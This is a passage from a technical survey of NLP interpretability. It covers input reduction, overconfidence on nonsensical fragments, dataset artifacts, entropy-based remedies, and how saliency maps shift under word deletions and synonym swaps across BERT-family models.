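Temperature scaling does not solve the problem of reduced inputs. Dividing every logit by T leaves the largest one largest, so scaling never changes the predicted label, and input reduction stops only when a deletion changes that label. With two labels, confidence is 1 / (1 + exp(−d/T)), where d is now the gap between the predicted label's logit and the other, so the text with the larger gap has the higher confidence at every temperature. Input reduction would therefore delete the same words in the same order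 and stop at the same place. For example, if a two-label classifier has a confidence of 0.78 on a full text and 0.91 on a fragment, these become 0.65 and 0.76 at T = 2, and the model is still more confident on the fragment.

T also depends on the held-out examples, which Guo and colleagues assume come from the same distribution as the test examples. Full questions don't show what the right confidence is for "did", so a model could be perfectly calibrated on full questions and still have a confidence of 0.99 on every fragment.

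Some calibration methods alter training and could change the predicted labels. Gupta, Kvernadze and Srikumar (2021), in *BERT & Family Eat Word Salad*, tried two of them on RoBERTa, a variant of BERT with improved pretraining. Label smoothing trains the model toward targets slightly short of certainty, and focal loss gives less weight to examples the model already gets right. Both roughly halved the calibration error on MultiNLI, a more varied successor to SNLI. But when the researchers reordered the words of a hypothesis, the model still kept its prediction about 80 percent of the time, compared with 82 percent without either method.

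Feng and colleagues also considered whether overfitting late in training causes the strange fragments. Guo and colleagues had observed an image network whose probabilities got worse late in training even as its test error fell from 29 to 27 percent. If late overfitting were the cause, models from earlier in training should be harder to reduce to such fragments. Feng and colleagues ran input reduction on versions of their SQuAD model saved after each pass through the training data. They report similar results for the earlier versions but give no numbers. This is evidence against late overfitting as the cause, but not against the broader argument about training, because the loss leaves out fragments from the first pass.

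### Clues in the wording of SNLI

For each SNLI premise, a crowd worker wrote one hypothesis that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone, using only single words and pairs of adjacent words. It labeled 67.0 percent of the SNLI test set correctly, compared with 34.3 percent for always choosing the most common label.

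The clues come from workers' shortcuts. Many wrote an entailed hypothesis by replacing a specific word with a general one, so "animal" and "outdoors" became signs of entailment. The instructions may have encouraged this by giving "There are animals outdoors" as an example answer for a premise about dogs in a field. "Sleeping" became a sign of contradiction because it contradicts almost any activity, and so did "cat", probably because so many premises describe dogs. Workers often made a neutral hypothesis by adding a detail such as "tall" or "sad", or a purpose for the action.

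A word like "sleeping" can therefore be real evidence for a label even when it looks meaningless, and the leftover pixels may also have been real evidence for the image classifiers.

Clues like these can't be the whole explanation. Gururangan and colleagues found that even the most telling words are fairly rare, and that half of all hypotheses with five or fewer tokens are entailments. Length should therefore push a model toward entailment when the hypothesis is one word, yet Feng and colleagues' model labeled "dancing" a contradiction. Clues also explain the choice of label better than the level of confidence. If the wording of a complete hypothesis gives the right label only two thirds of the time, a well-calibrated model relying on wording alone should average about two-thirds confidence.

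A classifier that is given only part of each input, such as the hypothesis without the premise, is called a partial-input baseline. When one does well, that part of the input contains clues to the label. In *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) showed that a dataset can contain clues even when the baseline does poorly. They inserted one code word into each premise and another into each hypothesis, so that the pair revealed the label but neither word did so alone. The baseline can't use these codes, but a model that is given both sentences can solve the dataset just by matching them.

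They found a natural version of this in SNLI. A BERT classifier given only the hypothesis reached 70.10 percent accuracy. Adding the last noun of the premise raised accuracy to 74.6 percent, so it solved 15 percent of the examples the hypothesis-only model got wrong. In one of these, the noun was "camera" and the hypothesis was "The young boy is crying". The noun doesn't contradict the hypothesis, but similar training examples described children smiling at a camera. Input reduction on SNLI leaves the whole premise in place, so a fragment like "dancing" could combine with words in the premise to form a clue that no hypothesis-only test would detect.

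Clues in a dataset also don't prove that a model depends on them when it has the full text. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, took SNLI examples that a model could solve without reading the premise properly and rewrote the premises to change the correct label. For the hypothesis "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert", they changed the premise's setting from a green field to the Sahara. If RoBERTa had relied on the hypothesis alone, it would have kept its old answer and been wrong. Its accuracy was between 76 and 90 percent for five of the six kinds of label change, and 42 percent for the sixth, neutral to entailment. So RoBERTa usually did use the premise, even on examples where the hypothesis had been enough.

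### What different models have in common

The 81.3 percent agreement between two architectures on reduced SNLI inputs rules out a quirk of one network as the main cause, but it fits both of the other explanations. The two models could have picked up the same clues from their shared training data. Goodfellow and colleagues would also predict agreement, because they think networks trained on the same task come to resemble the same linear classifier. In their digit experiments, when a linear model and a deeper network both misclassified an adversarial image, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6 percent of the time. A better test would compare models trained on different datasets.

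Longpre, Lu and DuBois (2020), in *On the Transferability of Minimal Prediction Preserving Inputs in Question Answering*, ran such a test on six reading-comprehension datasets. They compared DrQA, which is the LSTM-based SQuAD model from the 2018 work, with two pretrained transformers, BERT and XLNet. They used leave-one-out to choose each word to remove. As a control, they randomly shortened the same questions to the same lengths.

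They first considered calibration and pretraining. Earlier studies had found pretrained transformers to be better calibrated than older models and better at detecting unusual inputs. If those weaknesses caused the short fragments, BERT and XLNet should need more of the question. They did not:

| Dataset | Words in full question | Left by BERT | Left by XLNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 11.54 | 2.32 | 2.65 |
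| HotpotQA | 18.96 | 2.07 | 2.55 |
| NewsQA | 7.59 | 2.08 | 1.80 |
| Natural Questions | 9.17 | 1.22 | 1.26 |
| TriviaQA | 15.68 | 2.33 | 1.80 |
| SearchQA | 17.43 | 1.81 | 1.05 |

Input reduction shortened SQuAD questions to an average of 2.04 words for DrQA, only slightly fewer than for BERT. BERT was more confident on the reduced question than on the full one in 85 percent of cases, although choosing deletions by leave-one-out makes this more likely.

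Longpre and colleagues show that pretraining on a large body of text doesn't eliminate overconfidence on fragments. They also conclude that poor calibration doesn't explain this confidence, but their evidence doesn't establish that. The earlier studies had measured calibration on complete texts, and a model can be well calibrated on those and badly overconfident on fragments. A model that is more confident on "news" alone than on a full question about a news cinema is overconfident in the sense that Feng and colleagues meant.

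They also report that people found the transformers' fragments no easier to answer than DrQA's, but the comparison mixes two measures. They compare 32.0 percent exact matches for BERT with 31.7 for DrQA, which is an F1 score in the 2018 paper. The F1 score for BERT's fragments was 41.6. This higher score may not mean that BERT's fragments were clearer, because the people in the later study also did better on the full questions, with an F1 of 91.2 compared with 80.58.

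To test whether the fragments were accidents of training, Longpre and colleagues trained ten SQuAD models that differed only in their random starting point. They measured the overlap between two fragments as the number of shared words divided by the number of words in the two combined, counting repeated words, so "who defeat" and "who the defeat the" overlap by 50 percent. Fragments from two of these models overlapped by 57.1 percent on average, compared with 13.8 percent for random cuts. Fragments from different architectures overlapped by 26 to 32 percent, about twice the figure for random cuts.

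The test of dataset bias compared fragments from BERT models trained on different datasets. If the fragments reflected the habits of SQuAD's question writers, a model trained on NewsQA should keep different words from one trained on SQuAD. On every dataset, the models' fragments overlapped more than random cuts did, though the difference was small on SearchQA, a collection of quiz-show clues (16.0 percent for the fragments and 11.6 percent for random cuts).

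Models could also use fragments produced with other models. A BERT model trained on NewsQA had an F1 score of 78.2 on full SQuAD questions. It scored 61.3 on questions reduced using the SQuAD model, but 22.8 on questions cut at random to the same length. Averaged over all pairs of datasets, reduced questions closed 46.6 percent of the gap between randomly cut questions and full ones.

These results weaken the idea that fragments depend on the peculiarities of one dataset. Longpre and colleagues suggest that fragments contain signals that are useful for answering questions in general, even if people can't recognize them. Some of those signals may be ordinary. Apart from the empty question, the most common words in SQuAD fragments were "what", "who", "how" and "when", along with the question mark, and "who" indicates that the answer is a person. But the answers in all six datasets are stretches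 of text from a passage, so the datasets could also share a bias, such as a tendency for the answer to be the most prominent name, and success on another dataset would not reveal a bias that both have.

Longpre and colleagues report that the empty question was the most common fragment for SQuAD, at 40 percent. If so, the model gave its original answer in those cases with no question at all. A random cut to zero words produces the same empty question, so the model should have done well on at least those random cuts. But its F1 score on random cuts was 26.4, which is too low to fit the 40 percent figure unless the evaluation left out the empty questions.

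### Shuffled and half-deleted text

Gupta and colleagues damaged texts using fixed rules instead of searching for fragments that kept the prediction. Their nine transformations included sorting a text's words alphabetically, reversing or shuffling them, and deleting the half with the lowest gradient-based scores. For each transformation, crowd workers judged 80 to 100 percent of the results meaningless.

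After half the words were deleted, RoBERTa kept the same label for 72.7 percent of SNLI examples and 82.5 percent of SST-2 examples. One negative review read "A by-the-numbers effort that won't do much to enhance the franchise." When reduced to "a–n won do to franchise", it got the same label with the same confidence, 99.96 percent. Across all the transformations, average confidence was 92.46 percent on SNLI and 99.13 percent on SST-2, only slightly below the figures for intact text. So high confidence on damaged text also occurs without a search, although this deletion method also keeps the highest-scoring words.

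The large version of BERT was no better than the base version at reacting to the changed inputs. Across all nine transformations on MultiNLI, its prediction stayed the same 69.0 percent of the time, compared with 67.1 percent for the base version. Even LSTM-based models were no more sensitive to word order than BERT. All of these models are small by later standards, so the results don't show whether much larger language models behave the same way.

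For some tasks, it is too strict to say, as Gupta and colleagues do, that a meaningless text has no correct label and that a reliable model should be unsure of it. A shuffled review that contains "masterpiece" is still evidence that the review was positive. When they trained RoBERTa only on shuffled reviews, its accuracy on normal ones was 91.97 percent, compared with 94.04 percent after normal training, so the shuffled words must have contained most of the information needed for the task. This argument is harder to make for entailment, because word order can decide who did what to whom. People labeled the transformed entailment examples correctly only 35 percent of the time, close to chance, compared with 77 percent for the originals.

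Scrambling letters within words may destroy even less. *Typoglycemia under the Hood* (2025) examines words that become identical when their inner letters are rearranged, such as "form" and "from". It finds that such words are rare in a large collection of English and hypothesizes that context usually distinguishes them. The paper tests whether BERT can identify the intended word rather than how confident a classifier is, but it gives another reason not to assume that input that looks like nonsense contains no information.

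### Training models to be unsure

If models are overconfident on fragments because training ignores fragments, the obvious remedy is to include them. Feng and colleagues ran input reduction on every training example and collected the shortest results. They then continued training with an added term that rewards uncertainty on these reduced inputs. The term uses entropy, H(p) = −Σ pⱼ log pⱼ, which is zero when one label has all the probability and highest when every label is equally likely. The new objective, which training maximizes, is

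Σ log f(y | x) + λ Σ H(f(· | x̃))

The first sum runs over ordinary examples x with their labels y, and the second over reduced inputs x̃. The constant λ weights the second term and was 0.001 for SQuAD and SNLI. When the probabilities on a fragment are nearly equal, a small change can make another label the most probable, so input reduction should stop earlier.

After this training, the average reduced SQuAD question grew from 2.27 to 4.97 words. Reduced SNLI hypotheses grew from 1.50 to 2.20 words and VQA questions from 2.30 to 2.87. Accuracy on full inputs stayed almost the same, rising from 77.41 to 78.03 percent on SQuAD and changing by less than 0.1 points on the other two tasks. Before the training, the question about Astor's money was reduced to "did", and the model's confidence on that one word was 0.91. Afterward, the reduction stopped at "spend Astor money on?", with a confidence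 of 0.52.

Feng and colleagues then repeated both experiments with crowd workers. The table gives the new results and the change from the earlier ones, in percentage points:

| Task | Human accuracy (%) | Change | Preferred over random cut (%) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 51.61 | +19.89 | 62.75 | +9.05 |
| SNLI, entailment | 32.37 | +4.71 | 50.62 | +8.31 |
| SNLI, neutral | 50.50 | −2.16 | 58.94 | +8.30 |
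| SNLI, contradiction | 63.90 | +3.30 | 56.92 | +7.05 |
| VQA | 51.85 | +11.25 | 61.88 | +0.28 |

Feng and colleagues report that human accuracy rose on all three tasks. The gains on SQuAD and VQA were large, but the results on SNLI were mixed. Accuracy fell slightly for neutral examples and was still below one third for entailment. Longer fragments are also easier to understand, whatever the model does. The comparison with random cuts accounts for this because they made new random cuts to match the new lengths. In that comparison, the improvement on VQA disappears. The remedy worked best on SQuAD, where the fragments also grew most.

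A model might satisfy the new objective by learning to be unsure of anything short. To check whether input reduction was necessary, Feng and colleagues trained other models on inputs cut at random to the same lengths. The fragments from these models did not get longer, so a general distrust of short inputs can't explain the result. Goodfellow and colleagues found something similar with images. They trained a network to make no errors on random noise, but it still made errors when they adjusted the noise slightly in the direction of the gradient. In both cases, training on random meaningless inputs gave little protection against those found by a search.

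Longpre and colleagues tested whether the remedy also makes a model better at its task. They trained BERT on equal numbers of full and reduced questions, applying the entropy term to the reduced ones from the start of fine-tuning. The resulting SQuAD fragments were clearer to people, whose F1 score on them rose from 41.6 to 60.7. But the models' own F1, averaged over the six training sets, fell by 0.2 points on the dataset used for training and by 2.7 points (95 percent confidence interval ±1.1) on other datasets. On a version of SQuAD with misleading sentences added to the passages, it fell by 0.6 points on average, although the model trained on SQuAD gained 3.1.

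Longpre and colleagues conclude from this that the fragments contain useful signals, which the penalty trains a model to rely on less. They may be right, but they report no control that applies the penalty to random cuts, so the entropy term itself could have caused the loss. Either way, a model with more readable fragments is not necessarily better.

Gupta and colleagues instead aimed to make a model reject damaged text. Rejecting inputs below a confidence threshold worked poorly, even after temperature scaling. On SST-2 it caught only 35.79 percent of the meaningless texts. Entropy training before applying the threshold raised this to 95.41 percent. Training on transformed texts with an extra "invalid" label raised it to 96.35 percent, but accuracy on normal reviews was 92.78 percent, down from 94.04 for the original model. Training on one transformation also helped the model reject texts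 damaged by others. However, these tests used fixed transformations, and results with random cuts and random noise suggest that a search such as input reduction would be a harder test.

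## Why does the map change when the prediction does not?

Input reduction repeatedly deletes the word with the lowest saliency score and computes a new saliency map after each deletion. Feng and colleagues give an example in which the remaining words' scores changed considerably even though the prediction stayed the same.

In the SQuAD paragraph, QuickBooks sponsored a contest, and Death Wish Coffee beat nine other contenders to win a free commercial. The question is "What company won free advertisement due to QuickBooks contest?" Input reduction first deleted "contest". In the shortened question, "advertisement" had the highest leave-one-out score and "QuickBooks" had the lowest, so input reduction deleted "QuickBooks" next. After that deletion, "advertisement" had the lowest score and was the next word deleted.

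Both maps are calculated correctly, because leave-one-out scores are measured changes in confidence. But a developer would conclude from the first map alone that the model relied on "advertisement", and from the second alone that it ignored the word. Feng and colleagues call this second-order sensitivity: a slight change to the input can greatly change the attributions even when it barely changes the prediction. Researchers had already produced the same effect with images by searching for the alterations that would disturb the map most, whereas Feng and colleagues only deleted the word that seemed to matter least. They illustrate the effect with this one question and don't count how often maps change this much.

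### What a deletion does to the other scores

A little calculus shows why a harmless deletion can rearrange the map. Write aᵢ for the gradient × input score of word i, which approximates the fall in confidence when the word is deleted. If aᵢ is close to zero, confidence hardly moves. But the gradient for another word j also depends on the whole text, including word i, so moving xᵢ to zero changes that gradient too:

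∇ⱼf(x₋ᵢ) − ∇ⱼf(x) ≈ −Hⱼᵢ xᵢ

Here Hⱼᵢ is a matrix of cross-derivatives, which give the rate at which the gradient for word j changes as the embedding of word i moves. Taking the dot product with xⱼ gives the change in the score of word j:

change in aⱼ ≈ −xⱼ · (Hⱼᵢ xᵢ)

The change in confidence depends on ∇ᵢf, and the change in the other word's score depends on Hⱼᵢ. A function can have a small first derivative and a large cross-derivative at the same point. Input reduction removes a word with a low aᵢ, which limits the fall in confidence but not the change in the map.

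For leave-one-out, no approximation is necessary. Write x₋ᵢⱼ for the text without either word. The score of word j after the deletion of word i, minus its score before, is

[f(x₋ᵢ) − f(x₋ᵢⱼ)] − [f(x) − f(x₋ⱼ)] = −[f(x) − f(x₋ᵢ) − f(x₋ⱼ) + f(x₋ᵢⱼ)]

The bracket on the right measures the interaction between the two words. If their effects add up, as they do for the logit of a linear bag-of-words model, the bracket is zero and deleting one word does not change the other's score. The bracket also contains f(x₋ᵢⱼ), the confidence with both words missing, which a leave-one-out map of the full text does not use. A developer therefore could not have predicted the second map of the QuickBooks question from the first.

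### Two words that do the same job

A map can also change sharply when the model behaves sensibly. Suppose a sentiment classifier has 0.95 confidence in the label "positive" if a review contains "great", "superb" or both, and 0.5 if it contains neither. In a review with both words, deleting either one leaves the confidence at 0.95, so each has a leave-one-out score of 0. But in a new map made after deleting "great", "superb" scores 0.95 − 0.5 = 0.45 and is the only word with a nonzero score, even though the label and confidence are the same as before.

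Most people would judge the review the same way, since either word is enough to show that the reviewer liked the film and the second adds little. The zeros on the first map correctly show that removing one word does not change the model's output, but they mislead a reader who takes zero to mean that the model does not use the word.

Integrated gradients avoids the zero scores that leave-one-out gives when both words are present, but a word's score still jumps when the other word is removed, even though the prediction does not change. Let g and s equal 1 when "great" and "superb" are present and 0 when they are absent, and let the smooth function f = 0.5 + 0.45(g + s − gs) connect these cases. At g = s = 1 both derivatives are zero, so gradient × input gives zeros, as leave-one-out does. Integrated gradients instead averages the derivatives along the path g = s = α from the empty text. The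 derivative with respect to each word is 0.45(1 − α), which averages 0.225, so each word receives 0.225. When only "superb" remains, it receives 0.45.

No attribution method could keep the score of "superb" fixed here if it also met two reasonable conditions. Completeness requires the scores here to sum to 0.45, and two interchangeable words must get equal scores. Together, these conditions give "superb" a score of 0.225 when both words are present and 0.45 when it appears without the other. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) makes a related claim about separately trained models, that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once, though it describes its evidence on the words of a text as preliminary.

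Some of the shift can come from measuring importance by confidence instead of by the logit. Take a linear bag-of-words model with two labels, in which "great" and "superb" each add 3 to the logit and no other word matters. Removing either word lowers the logit by 3, whether or not the other is present. But it lowers confidence by about 0.045 if the other word is present and by 0.453 if it isn't, because the curve that converts logits to probabilities is nearly flat at a logit of 6 and much steeper lower down. In a two-label model of this kind, the curve changes the size of the words' importance scores but not their order, so it can't move the top-ranked word to the bottom.

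Redundancy doesn't explain the QuickBooks maps either, because deleting one of two redundant words raises the other's score, and the score of "advertisement" fell. A different interaction would produce that fall. The question asks for a company, and the paragraph names both Death Wish Coffee, the winner, and QuickBooks, the sponsor. Suppose the word "QuickBooks" in the question shifts the model toward the sponsor and "advertisement" shifts it back toward the winner. In an invented example, the confidence in Death Wish Coffee might be 0.9 with both words, 0.9 without "QuickBooks", 0.5 without "advertisement" and 0.9 without either. "Advertisement" would then score 0.4 while "QuickBooks" was present and 0 once it was deleted, because there would be nothing left to counteract. Feng and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it shows that the model was not necessarily behaving erratically.

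### Is the model or the map at fault?

In the "Broncos" question, the map accurately gave the team's name a low score, and the model was unreasonable to rely on it so little. With "great" and "superb", the model is reasonable and the map correctly shows that deleting either word alone has little effect, but a reader could easily conclude that the model ignores both. A developer therefore can't tell from a low score which of these has happened. Deleting words in pairs would help, because deleting both adjectives has a large effect, whereas deleting a word the model ignores adds no effect, whatever else is deleted with it.

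Tang, Chen and Ji (2022) tried to settle the question by experiment in *Identifying the Source of Vulnerability in Explanation Discrepancy*. They studied LIME and two methods that estimate Shapley values, which average a word's effect over many selections of the other words. All three methods need only the model's outputs on altered copies of a text, so they could add random noise in two places. Noise in the word embeddings passes through the model before it reaches the attribution method. Noise in the output probabilities bypasses the model, so if it changes the map, the attribution method must be responsible.

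Tang and colleagues tested a convolutional network, an LSTM and BERT on IMDB, SST-2, a set of news articles and a set of questions. As they added more noise to the embeddings, the map's ranking of words matched the original less and less. Adding noise to the outputs did not change the ranking, even at the highest level. They concluded that the model is probably the main source of unstable maps.

However, the absence of any effect is suspicious. At the highest level, the noise had a variance of 1, which is very large for a probability between 0 and 1. If each altered copy of a text had received its own noise, the rankings should have changed considerably. But the published formula has one noise term per label. If those terms were the same for every copy of a text, the noise shifted and rescaled all the outputs together. A common shift does not affect the ranking, because LIME's linear model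 absorbs it into the constant term and Shapley values cancel it by taking differences. A common positive factor also leaves the words in the same order. The stable ranking would then follow from arithmetic and would not be evidence that the attribution methods are reliable.

Tang and colleagues have better evidence from simulating LIME's regression step. They calculated its condition number, which limits how much the regression can magnify a relative error in the outputs when it computes the scores. In 500 simulated fits for a 20-word text, the condition number was always below 7, well under a common warning level of 30. This suggests that the regression doesn't greatly magnify small errors. They did not test gradient methods, which the cross-derivatives affect more directly.

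The calculus supports part of their conclusion, since the cross-derivative Hⱼᵢ is a property of the model's function, whatever method produced the map. But a large cross-derivative is not a defect in itself. A model needs interactions between words to handle "not good", and any model with interactions can have maps that shift.

### Swapping words for synonyms

Deleting a word usually damages a sentence, but replacing it with a synonym should do much less harm. Several researchers have therefore used synonyms to look for pairs of texts with nearly the same meaning and the same predicted label but very different saliency maps.

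Ivankay, Girardi and colleagues (2022) ran the broadest of these experiments in *Fooling Explanations in Text Classifiers*. They used five datasets, covering news topics, film and business reviews, and fake news, and trained up to six architectures on each: a convolutional network, two LSTMs, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet. They tested three kinds of map: plain gradients, integrated gradients and attention weights, the weights a network uses to combine information from different words. Their search finds the words whose removal changes the map most, tries synonyms for them, and keeps a synonym if it moves the map further from the original without changing the label. As a control, they chose both the words and the synonyms at random.

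The paper compares maps by Pearson correlation, which is 1 if the scores rise and fall together in exact proportion and 0 if they have no linear relationship. For a news item about Romanians offering the United States an air base, the correlation between the two maps was −0.07, while the model's confidence fell from 0.99 to 0.97. For a film review, the correlation was 0.18. These are the paper's showcase examples, but on average the search also lowered correlations more than random replacement did for every dataset, model and attribution method. No architecture was clearly more stable than the others under plain gradients or integrated gradients, though the attention weights of transformers seemed to change less than other explanations.

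To check that the new texts still resembled the old ones, Ivankay and colleagues used a separate neural network to convert each text into a vector. They then measured the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which is 1 for identical texts. It stayed above 0.7 in most cases, but texts that score this high can still differ in meaning. In the news item, the search replaced "rumsfeld" with "clinton", which changes who the Romanians were making their offer to. In the film review, "excitement" became "arousal" and "power" became "wattage". Common replacements elsewhere included "cinematographic" for "movie" and "goldman" for "reuters". A map that changes after such swaps may reflect a real difference between the texts.

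The swaps also changed the maps of models they weren't designed for. Ivankay and colleagues altered texts using one model and attribution method, then computed maps of those texts with others. The maps changed more than they did after random swaps, but less than when the search had access to the target. The peculiarities of one trained network therefore can't fully explain the changes. Awkward wording that affects many networks could be part of the explanation.

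Later the same year, Ivankay, Rigotti and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating the Adversarial Robustness of Attributions in Text with Transformers*, addressed the problem of poor synonyms. They took replacements from a language model that fills in masked words according to their context. They also changed the measure of fragility to a ratio:

k = (distance between the two maps) / (distance between the two texts)

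A large k means that a small change in the text produced a large change in the map. The short text "press the delete key" shows how the two searches differ. The earlier search changed "press" to "newspaper", with a text similarity of 0.8 and a correlation of 0.6 between the maps, so k was only 1.1. The new search changed "press" to "hit", with a text similarity of 0.98 and a correlation of −0.05, so k was 30. The model labeled both the original and the "hit" version negative, with confidences of 0.99 and 0.95.

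This change is nearly harmless. However, a change in one or two scores can reverse the correlation between maps of texts this short. Two longer examples had correlations of 0.02 and 0.27, with text similarities of 0.97 and 0.98. The first was a headline about the quarterback Ben Roethlisberger, in which "ben vs. the streak" became "ben vs. the steelers". Roethlisberger played for the Steelers, so a similarity of 0.97 didn't guarantee that the meaning stayed the same.

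The new search gave higher values of k than the old one for nearly all combinations of dataset, model and attribution method. Each search tries only some of the possible replacements, so the k it finds is a lower bound on how fragile the map is, and a low k doesn't show that the map is stable.

### How much do ordinary swaps change the map?

In *Perturbing Inputs for Fragile Interpretations in Deep Natural Language Processing*, Sinha, Chen and colleagues (2021) replaced words with near neighbors in a table of synonym embeddings and required the predicted label to stay the same. Among the acceptable candidates, they chose either the one whose saliency map differed most from the original or one at random. They report averages that separate the effect of searching for a different map from the effect of replacing words at all.

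The table gives the average rank correlation between the original map and the new one for integrated gradients on SST-2. A value of 1 means both maps rank the words in the same order. DistilBERT is a smaller version of BERT, and the third model is a BERT given extra training on texts designed to make it change its label.

| Words swapped | DistilBERT, searched | DistilBERT, random | RoBERTa, searched | RoBERTa, random | Robust BERT, searched | Robust BERT, random |
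|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10% | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.53 | 0.73 |
| 10–20% | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| 20–30% | 0.42 | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.42 |
| 30–40% | 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.43 |
| 40–50% | 0.31 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.14 | 0.36 |

In the first row, random swaps account for more than half of the correlation's fall from 1 for all three models. With DistilBERT, for example, random swaps lower the correlation by 0.20, and the search lowers it by a further 0.15. Writers and editors routinely make similar changes without meaning to change the map, so the random columns may be more relevant to them than the searched ones.

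The true average correlations may be lower than these, because Sinha and colleagues set all negative correlations, which are the most extreme disagreements, to zero before averaging.

A second measure gives a milder picture. Sinha and colleagues took the half of the words with the strongest scores on each map and counted how many appeared in both halves. With up to 10 percent of the words swapped, the overlap for DistilBERT was 0.77 after the search and 0.81 after a random choice. Two halves chosen blindly would overlap by 0.5 on average, so a good deal of the original set remained. At this level, the search changed the order of the words more than it changed which words were near the top. (The results for LIME on SST-2 are harder to use, because the paper prints identical numbers for rank correlation and for overlap, presumably by mistake.)

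The label can also stay the same while the model's confidence changes considerably. In one example, "a sometimes tedious film" became "a sometimes exasperating film", then "a sometimes exasperating flick" and finally "a occasionally exasperating flick". The model labeled all four negative, but its confidence went from 0.98 to 0.97, 0.86 and 0.57. By the last step it was close to switching labels, so a different map is unsurprising. The first swap is more troubling because the map had already begun to shift when the confidence had barely changed. On average, DistilBERT's confidence on SST-2 fell from 0.97 to 0.82 after four swaps. RoBERTa's stayed at 0.98 and its maps still changed, so falling confidence can't fully explain the changes.

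The new sentences were also less natural. Sinha and colleagues measured perplexity, which is higher when a language model assigns lower probability to the words in a text. Perplexity averaged about 131 for the original SST-2 sentences and about 286 for the ones selected against DistilBERT.

### The objection that the model's reasoning has changed

All of these experiments assume that a reliable method should give similar maps for similar texts with the same label. Ivankay and colleagues take this assumption from Jacovi and Goldberg's account of faithfulness, which holds that a model should have similar reasons for similar decisions. Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021) reject it in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*. Slight changes to a text can make a neural network give a different label, so they can also make it use different evidence for the same label. With only two labels, even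 a model that reasoned at random would repeat its earlier answer half the time. If the model uses different evidence, a faithful map has to change too, and these experiments would wrongly count that change against the map.

This objection is hard to test, because we can't use an attribution method to determine whether the model's reasoning has changed. Ju and colleagues avoided the problem by building a model in two parts. The first part selects some of the words in a text. The second part receives only those words and chooses a label, so it can't use any word that the first part left out. The first part selected 20 percent of the words for SST-2, where the model reached 85.6 percent accuracy, and 40 percent for MultiNLI.

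They then searched for synonym swaps that kept the label but changed the selection as much as possible, counting each synonym as the same word as the one it replaced. With 10 percent of the words swapped, 31.8 percent of the SST-2 sentences had a new selection that shared no words with the original selection. With 20 percent swapped, 50.5 percent did. In these cases, the label came from entirely different words, so an accurate map would have had to highlight those words instead.

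The experiment proves that this can happen, but not that it did happen in the synonym experiments on ordinary classifiers. BERT doesn't discard four-fifths of a sentence before it chooses a label. A model that must make an all-or-nothing choice may switch from one word to another when an ordinary classifier would only weight them slightly differently. SST-2 sentences are short, so a selection contains about four words. Review sentences also often contain more than one clue to the reviewer's opinion, so the two-part model could be switching between clues such as "great" and "superb".

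A fair test of an attribution method therefore needs a reason to believe that the model handled both texts the same way. Ju and colleagues suggest leaving out low-confidence predictions, because a model's reasoning is more random when its confidence is low. This would exclude the "exasperating flick" example, where the confidence was 0.57, but not "hit the delete key", where it was 0.95.

They also suggest testing the methods on models trained against adversarial texts, but the results of Sinha and colleagues are not encouraging. In the first row of the table, the BERT trained this way has the lowest correlations of the three models, even after random swaps. Sinha and colleagues did not compare it with an ordinary BERT, so the training may not be the cause, but it evidently didn't produce stable maps. Such training teaches a model to keep its label, which the model can do in many different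 ways.

A more direct check would be to make the same deletions in both texts. Suppose integrated gradients gives very different scores for "press the delete key" and "hit the delete key". If deleting each word or pair of words has the same effect on the model's confidence in both texts, the difference in scores comes from the attribution method. If the effects differ, the change in the map reflects a difference in how the model responds. The check would also need people to confirm that the texts mean the same thing, and random swaps to show how much change is normal.

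For some uses of a saliency map, it doesn't matter whether the model or the saliency method caused the map to change. If a doctor gets different maps for two equivalent descriptions of a patient, she can't take either as a general account of how the model treats such patients, even if each is accurate for its own wording.

### Stability in recent work on language models

Studies from 2025 and 2026 have measured the stability of maps again, mostly with less demanding tests. *Empirical Characterization of Rationale Stability Under Controlled Perturbations for Explainable Pattern Recognition* (2026) tested BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT on original and paraphrased texts. On the SST-2 test set, its index of explanation stability fell from 0.110 on the original texts to 0.095 on the paraphrases for BERT, and from 0.200 to 0.179 for RoBERTa. These drops are modest, and Sinha and colleagues had used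 the same kinds of model five years earlier.

*Explaining Large Language Models with gSMILE* (2025) tested much larger models by adding one token to the end of each of ten prompts and comparing the sets of most important tokens before and after. The overlap, again the number of shared tokens divided by the number in the two sets combined, averaged 0.62 for OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, 0.45 for a 70-billion-parameter LLaMA 3.1 and 0.44 for Claude 2.1. By this measure, one extra token replaced a substantial share of the important ones. But ten prompts is a small sample, and the score compares only the important tokens, so we can't tell from it whether the models' responses changed too.

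*Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) deals with redundancy, the problem in the "great" and "superb" example. Prompts to language models often repeat information, and many attribution methods divide the credit between the repetitions. The paper proposes a method, RISE, meant to resist this. When the researchers paraphrased prompts, the rank correlation between RISE's scores before and after averaged 0.69, and the overlap between the five highest-scoring parts averaged 0.86. Some older methods gave more stable rankings than RISE but were more inclined to split credit between duplicates, so a stable ranking did not show that a method had dealt with repeated information.

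None of these studies runs a synonym search like those of 2021 and 2022 against a large language model. Such a search would need a stricter definition of an unchanged prediction, because a model that writes whole sentences can give the same answer in different words.

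## Does the map depend on what the model has learned?

In the synonym experiments, maps changed too much, but a map can also change too little. Replacing a model's learned weights with random numbers leaves it unable to do its task, so a map that explained the learned behavior should change too. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, built two tests on this idea and found that some popular methods for images failed them. In 2021 two teams tried similar tests on text and got results that seem to conflict. One found that a BERT classifier's maps changed as soon as its top layer had random weights. The other found that maps for trained and untrained classifiers highlighted mostly the same words.

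### Random weights and random labels

The parameter randomization test compares two maps of the same input, one from a trained network and one from a network of the same design with random weights. Adebayo and colleagues mostly randomized the weights in a cascade, starting with the output layer and adding the next layer down at each step until no learned weights were left. They computed a new map after each step.

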